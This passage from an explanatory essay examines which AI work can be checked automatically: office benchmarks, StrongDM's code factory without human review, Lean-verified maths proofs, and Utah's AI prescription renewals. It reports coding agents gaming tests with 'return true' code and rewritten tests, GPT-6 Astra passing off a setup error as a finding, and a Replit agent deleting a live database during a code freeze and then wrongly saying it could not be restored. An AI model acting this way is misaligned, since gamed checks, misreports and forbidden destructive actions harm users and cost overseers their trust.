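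Training and revision may widen the gap further. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, seems very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. The index's own drafting process carries some of this risk, because an agent that revises until an AI critic approves the draft might fix only the faults that AI can detect.

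AI checks are still useful for some purposes. The Center found that the critic improved the finished work, and that the automated judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did. A critic helps if it catches some of the faults, and a ranking can be accurate even if the judge overrates every model, as long as it does so by about the same amount. Final approval is much more demanding, because every fault the checker misses goes to the client.

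### Why office tasks look so much easier

AI does far better on other tests of professional work. GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations and consists mostly of research and writing. One task is to use a spreadsheet to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Another is to reply by email to an enquiry about a US government savings plan. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, much as in the Remote Labor Index.

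A third benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (Hsia, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It gives agents a working environment with files and office tools. Brand and Burnham compared all three benchmarks in February 2026.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 real commissions | 1,320 devised by experts | 480 devised by experts |
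| Usual output | 3D models, video, images, sound | Documents and spreadsheets | Short written answers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Who judges | People, against a professional's work | People, against a professional's work | An AI, against a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |

Experts preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work or called it a tie on 74% of tasks, and today's models would probably score higher. OpenAI now also uses an internal second version of the test with longer projects, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Scores on APEX-Agents have risen even faster. Mercor, the company that runs that test, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on its leaderboard, *APEX Benchmarks*, though this score is from a revised version that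 may not be strictly comparable.

Brand and Burnham warn against reading such scores as the share of a job that AI can take over, because the tasks are self-contained. In GDPval, the agent gets all the instructions and files it needs at the start and submits its work once. An employee has to find out what the manager really wants, work out which of several files is current, and remember company policy, and she gets comments on a first draft. A model could prepare a perfect quote from a complete brief and still be unable to do an account manager's job.

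This explains the gap between GDPval and real office work, but not the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, whose briefs are just as self-contained. Brand and Burnham suggest two reasons for the second gap. The freelance projects take people longer, and AI is weaker with images, sound and video than with text. The Center's later finding about working time counts against the first reason, so the second is more likely.

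Text is also easier to check. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts only about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another, although OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them. Grading is easier still in APEX-Agents, where the AI judge only checks an answer for specific facts.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own work, where the models have to gather the context themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) applied the standards they use for employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A person still had to find and fix mistakes in every task, and the requirements the models missed may have been the hardest ones, so this result does not mean that 65% of the work was usable.

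One of those mistakes would be hard to spot in a finished report. GPT-6 Astra was given a small experiment to run on other AI models, and it set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader would have had to check the experiment's set-up to discover that this finding was false.

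The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgement. Newer models have not changed the overall result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The difference between defined and open-ended work is clearest with charts. When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style from examples, it crammed in too much information, while a human designer made a simple chart that readers could follow. But Hong and colleagues dropped a more basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

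## Software released without human code review

Software should suit AI better than floor plans do, because anyone can run a program and see whether it works. Most companies still want a person to read the code. In code review, a colleague reads a programmer's proposed change and either approves it or asks for corrections before it goes live. StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can log in to which systems. In July 2025 it set up a team of three engineers to find out how far they could get without writing any code by hand.

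*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. Justin McCarthy, who co-founded StrongDM and was its chief technology officer, calls the result a software factory. He traces the idea to an October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before the update, an agent that worked on a program for a long time accumulated errors until the program collapsed, but with the updated model, long runs began to make programs better.

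### What replaces the reviewer

The team first tried ordinary automated tests, which run code and compare the result with the right answer. The agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing code that consists only of "return true". In a login system, this code would pass any test that tries a valid password, but it would let in anyone with an invalid one too. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code, because the tests were stored in the same place as the code.

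The factory that McCarthy and StrongDM's *The Principles* describe works roughly like this:

1. An engineer supplies a starting point, which can be a full specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing program.
2. Agents write the code and run it.
3. Simulated users work through scenarios. A scenario is a story about someone using the software from beginning to end, and the team often stores it outside the codebase, where the coding agents cannot see it.
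4. A language model judges whether each run would have satisfied the user.
5. The results go back to the coding agents, which revise the program. The loop continues until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

Step 4 produces a score instead of a pass or a fail:

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user ÷ all observed runs

The team needed to measure satisfaction as a fraction because much of its software contains AI agents, which may respond differently each time. If 950 of 1,000 runs would satisfy the user, satisfaction is 95%.

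StrongDM's software manages permissions across outside services such as Slack and Google Drive. These services limit how often a program can use them and may block one that behaves oddly, so the agents built working copies of six services to run the scenarios on. The team calls these copies digital twins. Simon Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, describes the method in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026). As he understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write an imitation. To keep the copy faithful, they required it to work with the popular software libraries that programmers use to connect to the real service. In the copy of Slack, invented employees introduce themselves to their colleagues and then need access to various systems. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on the copies, including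 failures that would be dangerous to try on a live service.

StrongDM's *Techniques* says the engineers judge the resulting code only by its behaviour, as if it were a trained neural network. But an auditor could read the code, so the company is giving up a check it could have.

### What the engineers decide, and what it costs

StrongDM's *Factory* describes the remaining human work as "intent specification and systems-level correction". Engineers decide what the software should do, which situations it has to handle and which constraints matter. When the output is bad, they are supposed to fix the specification, the scenarios or the factory itself, and leave the code to the agents.

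McCarthy's rule of thumb is that a team should spend at least $1,000 per engineer per day on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Willison estimates this at $20,000 a month and writes that it makes the approach far less interesting to him, since he manages with a $200 monthly subscription. The figure now looks less extravagant, at least for a leading laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices.

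Only three months after the team started, Willison saw working demonstrations of the coding agent, the copied services and a swarm of simulated testers. The team has since published a program of about 32,000 lines for storing agents' conversations. It also released its coding agent as three documents with no code, for readers to give to their own agents. However, McCarthy's post contains no satisfaction scores or bug counts, so it shows that three people can produce a lot of software this way but not how good the software is.

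### What hidden scenarios can miss

Hiding the scenarios prevents an agent from rewriting them or writing code that handles only those examples, but this protection weakens with use. Machine-learning researchers keep back some of their data as a "holdout set" to test a finished model. If they keep adjusting the model until it does well on that set, the score is no longer a fair test. StrongDM's loop does something similar when it sends results back to the agents until the hidden scenarios pass. To counter this, the engineers have to keep supplying new scenarios.

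Scenarios also cover only what somebody thought of. A proof checker can establish that a mathematical argument holds in every case, whereas scenarios test only a sample of cases. This matters particularly for security software, where the worst faults are things the program allows that nobody asked for. An engineer will write a scenario in which a new accountant gets access to the finance folder, but she may not think of the former contractor who can still open it through an old link. A reviewer who reads the code might notice this flaw without a scenario for it.

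The satisfaction score has a related weakness, because it counts all unsatisfactory runs equally. At 99%, the remaining 1% might involve confusing menus or unauthorized access to payroll data. The copied services could also hide mistakes. If Slack's documentation is wrong about some detail, the copy and the software built to work with it may contain the same error, and every scenario will pass until the software is used with the real Slack.

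Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* focuses on the AI judge, which may miss the same problems as the coding agents because it is the same kind of model. The AI-run shop and the automated judge of freelance projects had similar problems. The risk is probably smaller for software, since an agent can operate a login page more easily than a 3D modelling program.

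### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared automated tests with human reviewers. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions and found none that the projects could have added to their code without changes. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but these needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs each, about a third of the time the average task had originally taken a person. Only one of the four failed at its main job, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and most had poor documentation or formatting.

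The second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), was much larger and used better judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR adjusted its results to count a 68% approval rate as 100%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

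StrongDM could reply that some of these rejections don't matter to it. Maintainers turned down some code for being long-winded or ignoring a project's conventions, which mostly troubles people who have to read it. In 2025, METR considered whether agents could do without such standards but thought it unlikely, because the standards help any large project grow. Maintainers also rejected changes that did not fix the problem or that broke something else, and those would harm users whether or not anyone had read the code.

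The agents in the study had one attempt and no feedback, while StrongDM's agents revise their work many times. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the faults. "Half" is therefore too high an estimate of how much unacceptable work gets through a software factory in late 2026. The study is better evidence that a change can pass its tests and still be unacceptable.

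Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers often write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test may reject a different solution that works equally well. METR checked 27 issues for this error and found it in only one.

*Introducing FrontierCode* describes a more recent benchmark from Cognition, which gives a solution zero if it has any fault that would lead a maintainer to block it. On the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 13.4%. Cognition sells coding agents, chose those tasks for their difficulty and has since released a second version of the benchmark, so the score is weak evidence of how current models perform in everyday work.

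### Evidence on defects from 2026

Software needs maintenance for years, and a new feature can break an old one. Researchers at Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba tested how well agents maintain software by giving them an old version of a real program to update over as many as 20 rounds. The updates had taken people an average of 233 days. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided breaking working code in 76% of the tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 and under 20% for most models, according to Journal du Net's *Dette technique*. Today's models are stronger and have probably improved on this. StrongDM's requirement that old scenarios keep passing should also catch many such breakages, if a scenario covers the feature.

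The largest study of coding agents in ordinary companies comes from Fiona Chen and James Stratton at Harvard. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that they analysed the work records of more than 700 software companies up to March 2026. After a company introduced agents:

- its programmers produced 30% more lines of code;
- the number of software releases did not rise significantly;
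- a proposed change took 49% longer to get through review;
- the share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction nearly doubled.

Reviewers who send back nearly twice the share of changes are presumably finding faults in them. A company that dropped human review would remove what an advocate of the software factory would see as a bottleneck that cancels the gain from writing code faster, but it would also release any of those faults that its automated checks missed. Chen and Stratton measured requests for correction, not bugs that reached customers, so their figures don't show how serious the faults were. Reviewers may also be stricter with code they suspect an AI wrote.

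Agents can produce large programs that run. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days. The agents wrote, tested and reviewed the code for a prototype operating system, which boots on a laptop and has its own disk and network drivers.

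Keeping such a program sound is harder, as a case quoted by Willison (2026) suggests. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a very widely used program for transferring data. In November 2026 he examined versions that agents had rewritten in the programming language Rust. The agents had turned 185,000 lines of code into 340,000 in a little over three weeks. In that time, curl's own developers fixed about 200 bugs, including a few security holes, and the rewrites had none of those fixes. Agents could copy the fixes across, but curl is decades old, and if its developers are still finding bugs at that rate, no team is likely to think of every necessary scenario in advance.

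### How often agents finish unaided

OpenAI's figures show that its agents' work still needs checking. In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

The figures vary much more between kinds of work than between those two lengths. The table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others specific tasks, so they may overlap.

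| Kind of work at OpenAI | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Agents did best at watching or explaining something and worst at writing code that must fit into a large existing system. The bottom row is closest to what a software factory does. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved, so greater ability may not account for all of the rise since March.

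These rates determine how good an automatic check has to be. Suppose a check approves all good work and catches 90% of bad work. Of 100 monitoring tasks, 79 are good and about 2 of the 21 failures get through, so fewer than 3% of the approved results are bad. Of 100 tasks in the bottom row, 25 are good and 7 or 8 failures get through, so about 23% of the approved results are bad. The check is therefore adequate for monitoring but far too weak for the tasks in the bottom row. Repeated attempts would improve the bottom-row results, but each new attempt is also another chance for bad work to get through.

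A company that wants agents to succeed 80% of the time without help has to give them very short tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from the companies' own data that agents reach this level on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished may need substantial correction, so OpenAI's researchers often supervise the agents closely.

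### The Replit database deletion

Coding agents often have permission to run commands as well as write code, and a command can do damage immediately. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs. On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted his live database of business contacts. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. When he questioned the agent, it called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part", according to Nolan (2025), *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*.

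Lemkin also believed the agent when it claimed it could not undo the deletion. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that Replit's own instructions explained how to restore an app and its database to an earlier state. Replit did recover the data, according to Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Code review would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent ran a destructive command rather than submitting a change for someone to read. Having a person on the loop didn't prevent it either: Lemkin was working with the agent every day and had already complained that it ignored his freezes, but he didn't know about the deletion until after it took effect.

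The most important missing safeguard was a technical barrier between the agent and the live data. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction, which a language model can fail to follow, much as Luna failed to apply its own handbook. If the agent had been working on a copy of the database, or had lacked permission to delete records, the same mistake would have done very little damage. Replit seems to have agreed, since its fixes included separate databases and safer recovery, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. StrongDM's copied services offer similar protection during testing, because an agent that wipes an imitation of Google Drive doesn't destroy anyone's real files. However, they can't protect customers once the finished software is managing the real Google Drive.

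The second safeguard, recovery, worked only after a delay. Lemkin's information about whether he could get the data back came from the agent that had just deleted it. Users need to know how to undo an agent's actions without asking the agent.

### Who answers for code nobody has read

An error that no person saw could let an intruder into a customer's systems through StrongDM's software. The Stanford article asks who would be liable: the engineers who designed the factory, the AI company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. It argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work.

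StrongDM defends the practice by arguing that people still define what the system should do and which constraints matter, and that validation takes the place of review. It also partly addresses accountability by selling an identity system that links every AI agent to a human sponsor, to help an organisation identify who authorised each action. This would not establish whether the sponsor had taken enough care, and a sponsor who never sees the code has little evidence to judge it by except the scores.

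StrongDM seems the natural place to start in assigning responsibility, since it chose the process and takes the customer's money. The article's other two problems are harder to solve. A customer who asks how StrongDM tested the product may learn that its satisfaction score was above a threshold, but no industry standard defines a sufficient score, and auditors have no method for examining one. Contracts don't protect the customer either, because software companies still use the disclaimers they wrote when people read the code. A customer could therefore easily identify the responsible company and still recover nothing from it.

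The article also warns that engineers who stop reading code may lose the ability to work out why it failed. Holmes reports in *GitHub’s Ex-CEO Bets On a Future in Which Humans No Longer Look* that Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, doesn't look at much of the code behind it. Thomas Dohmke, the former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, thinks this could become normal for most application developers. His new company monitors AI-written code, so he still expects customers to pay for some other form of oversight.

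The article suggests a new kind of warranty as one remedy, in which the seller promises a certain satisfaction score or scenario coverage and pays if the software falls short. It found no company offering one, which it attributes to insurers, who have no way to price the risk, and investors, who would see the warranty as a voluntary liability. According to EAIS Charlotte, McCarthy now runs Diffusion, a company that builds software factories for "high-consequence settings". Customers in those settings have the most to lose from an error in code nobody has read, and the strongest reason to insist on such a warranty.

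## Mathematical research with machine-checked proofs

Proving an open mathematical conjecture is about as non-routine as mental work gets, since nobody can write down rules for having the right idea. But a program can check a finished proof if its author spells out every logical step. This check covers the whole proof, whereas software tests cover only the cases somebody thought of.

Until recently people did nearly all of this checking, and sometimes they could not finish it. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* recalls the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. Tom Hales's proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations. After years of review, the referees still could not certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. AI makes the shortage of referees worse. An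 internal OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Its creator, de Moura (2026), demonstrates it in *Lean* on the simple theorem that the square of an odd number is odd.

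The author first has to define "odd". A number n is odd if some whole number k exists for which n = 2k + 1. The theorem is then `odd n → odd (n * n)`, or "if n is odd, so is n times n". The author proves it in a series of moves, and after each one Lean displays what is left to prove:

1. Assume that n is odd, which gives a k with n = 2k + 1.
2. Replace n with 2k + 1. It remains to find an m for which (2k + 1)² = 2m + 1.
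3. Propose m = 2k² + 2k.
4. Have Lean do the algebra. Both sides come to 4k² + 4k + 1, so the proof is complete.

Only step 3 takes any thought. If the author proposed m = 2k² + k instead, the right-hand side would be 4k² + 2k + 1 and Lean would reject the proof.

A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check, using only basic rules of logic. It applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. Lean has had bugs, like any software, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and they are unlikely to all share the same bug, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The kernel also contains no language model, so it doesn't share an AI author's blind spots, unlike the AI judge of freelance projects, which probably did.

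With a checker this strict, a low success rate does little harm. Suppose a model proves 400 of 4,000 conjectures and writes a plausible but wrong proof for each of the others. A check that caught 90% of the wrong proofs would approve the 400 correct ones and 360 wrong ones, so almost half of the approved proofs would be wrong. Lean would approve only the 400 correct proofs, and the 3,600 failures would only waste some computing time.

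### What Lean leaves to people

Lean verifies that a proof proves the statement in the file, but a person still has to judge whether that statement matches what its author meant. Suppose the author of the small example mistypes the definition of "odd" as n = 2k. The theorem then states that the square of an even number is even, which is true, so Lean will accept a proof of it under the name "the square of an odd number is odd".

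Research-level definitions are much longer, and experts can disagree about whether they fit. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory exists, meaning that the equations physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces have a sound mathematical basis. This is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million award. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists compared the Lean version with the problem and said they were satisfied, though they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof.

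Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, disagrees with OpenAI's description of the result. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official problem excludes proofs of "weak existence", which show that a theory exists without establishing properties such as the mass gap (the absence of massless particles). He argues that weak existence is what OpenAI proved. Because his objection is about which theorem was proved, a perfect score from Lean doesn't resolve it. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, still calls the proof a very important milestone.

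A Lean proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, where they asked ChatGPT to turn a written proof into Lean. The theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, was true, but the written proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so anyone who took it as confirmation of the written proof would have been misled.

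They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version uses five because it uses a different argument. The main theorem is still proved. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But a mathematician who borrows an estimate from the paper is relying on text that Lean has not checked.

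Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no computer can do. This limit applies to methods meant to work for every text, and it doesn't prevent an expert from comparing one particular paper with its Lean version.

Finally, a proof can be correct without helping anyone understand the result. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean proof is about 17 million lines long. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".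 It also quotes the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł, who objects that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that this proof does not answer the question at all.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model mostly received one prompt per problem. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, each of which solves an open problem or makes progress on one. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the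 results it considered significant enough.

Lean code accompanied about 42% of the main results in the mathematical work OpenAI published, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and about 45% of the papers, according to the Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, citing the news site Retraction Watch. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean catches sign errors like this one because the next line no longer follows. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un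 error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). That would have been better, since readers could have relied on those theorems from the first day.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share, but the count covers only the first day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some unformalised proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, because without them other mathematicians can't work out which kinds of problem it is good at.

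Finding out which results matter has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant and one verified in Lean. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

Some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that some mathematicians suspect the model chose them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, objects to the whole approach. Its statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, argues that mathematicians have their own view of what counts as progress, informed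 by the history of their field. The association is hardly neutral, but Lean cannot determine what counts as progress, because it verifies proofs of pointless theorems as readily as proofs of important ones.

*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which describes an earlier batch of OpenAI's results, states that the company's model generated the arguments, that its staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs, and that the company takes responsibility for their correctness. That promise is much easier to keep for a theorem that Lean has checked.

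### A proof that people worked through

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, from 2008, implies that a quantum computer is never exponentially faster than an ordinary one on random data, which lack the hidden patterns that quantum computers exploit. In November 2026 the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof produced by a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day, according to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026).

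According to the company's published files, Lean checked the four final theorems, with no gaps or added assumptions, and two independent implementations repeated the check. Lean did not check the written paper. One theorem also depends on a result by other authors that nobody has translated into Lean. A human reader has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original conjecture. David Turturean, who developed the system, reviewed the paper and is named as responsible for its correctness.

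The company also showed the proof to specialists before announcing it, including four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case that August. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote that he considered the proof correct but did not fully understand it himself, and that leading researchers had worked through and explained it. A few experts could review the proof because they had one result to read instead of 722.

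Matt Pines, the company's chief executive, notes that physics lacks this advantage because a calculation about the physical world still needs an experiment to confirm it. Most research has the same limitation or a worse one.

### AI research with no checker

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions whose answers can't be checked mechanically. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers. The agent could not look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

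One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and access to the web and processors for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early ones, but the problems began when the agents' ideas ran into difficulty.

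The agent with the personas question planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches to the detector on small tests, discarded them all within 14 hours, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Lean would reject a proof that inferred a general impossibility from six failures, but nothing in the agent's working environment rejected that inference.

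The agents had AI reviewers, which recognised many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Because both papers were bad, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers were good judges.

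Two papers is a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, had similar faults, though this agent used the entire budget in just over two days. One model or one set of tools is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The study doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

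Agents do much better when they only have to improve a score on a clear measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery, that public benchmarks measure. The best methods significantly reduced all ten. A benchmark is a weaker check than Lean, since a model can score better on a test of deception and still deceive people in situations the test doesn't cover.

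### Choosing what to work on

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge which ideas in AI safety research deserve an experiment. Experienced researchers compared proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept 92 pairs on which they had a strong preference, and a model had to pick the proposal they preferred in each pair. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for an experienced researcher.

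A model that guessed would score 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs it could easily score anywhere from 40% to 60%. Fable 5's result is therefore only weak evidence that the model has any judgement.

The human preferences are also an imperfect standard, because they are opinions about which project looks more promising, and nobody ran all the projects to check. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

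A larger study avoids part of this problem by looking at what researchers went on to do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had agents write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared them with the papers the same research communities published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the general directions people pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. This matches the detector and persona experiments, where the first ideas were sound and the follow-up was poor.

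Comparing proposals with what people did could penalise a brilliant idea that everyone else had missed. That probably did not happen here, because experts who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those with no human counterpart.

### How far difficulty and delegability come apart

How hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether AI can do it without them. Mathematicians have failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, while researchers write thousands of acceptable conference papers every year. Yet a laboratory can leave a model to attempt a famous conjecture over a weekend with little risk, because Lean will reject an invalid proof before anyone relies on it. If the laboratory lets an agent choose and carry out its next research project unsupervised, it may get a polished paper with a false conclusion and have no quick way to detect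 the error.

Part of this contrast arises because the models behind the biggest mathematical results were stronger than those Kirgis and colleagues tested. But the agents in that study handled all the engineering and still failed at the research, so the kind of task matters too.

Even in mathematics, people can hand over the search for a proof and the checking of its logic more safely than the choice of problem or the wording of the theorem. The work left to people can be small. For Yang-Mills, the five physicists could focus on whether the formal statement matched the problem, instead of refereeing 1,147 pages line by line. About two weeks after the announcement, they said they were satisfied, but Woit still disputes what the theorem establishes.

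## Prescription renewals without a doctor in Utah

Utah is testing whether AI can decide if a patient should go on taking a drug. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a New York start-up, would use AI to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A renewal authorises a further supply of a drug that the patient already takes. No program can reliably reject bad renewals the way Lean rejects bad proofs, and a wrong decision may not cause harm until weeks later.

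Utah law allows only licensed professionals to renew prescriptions. However, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can set a rule aside for one company for a limited time if the company's industry regulator agrees, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Doctronic and the state signed a 12-month contract in October 2025, according to the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The licensing authority promises in the contract not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the terms. Federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, and a state cannot waive it. But the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

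### From identity check to pharmacy

The agreement sets out the process in detail:

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and compares the name with the verified identity.
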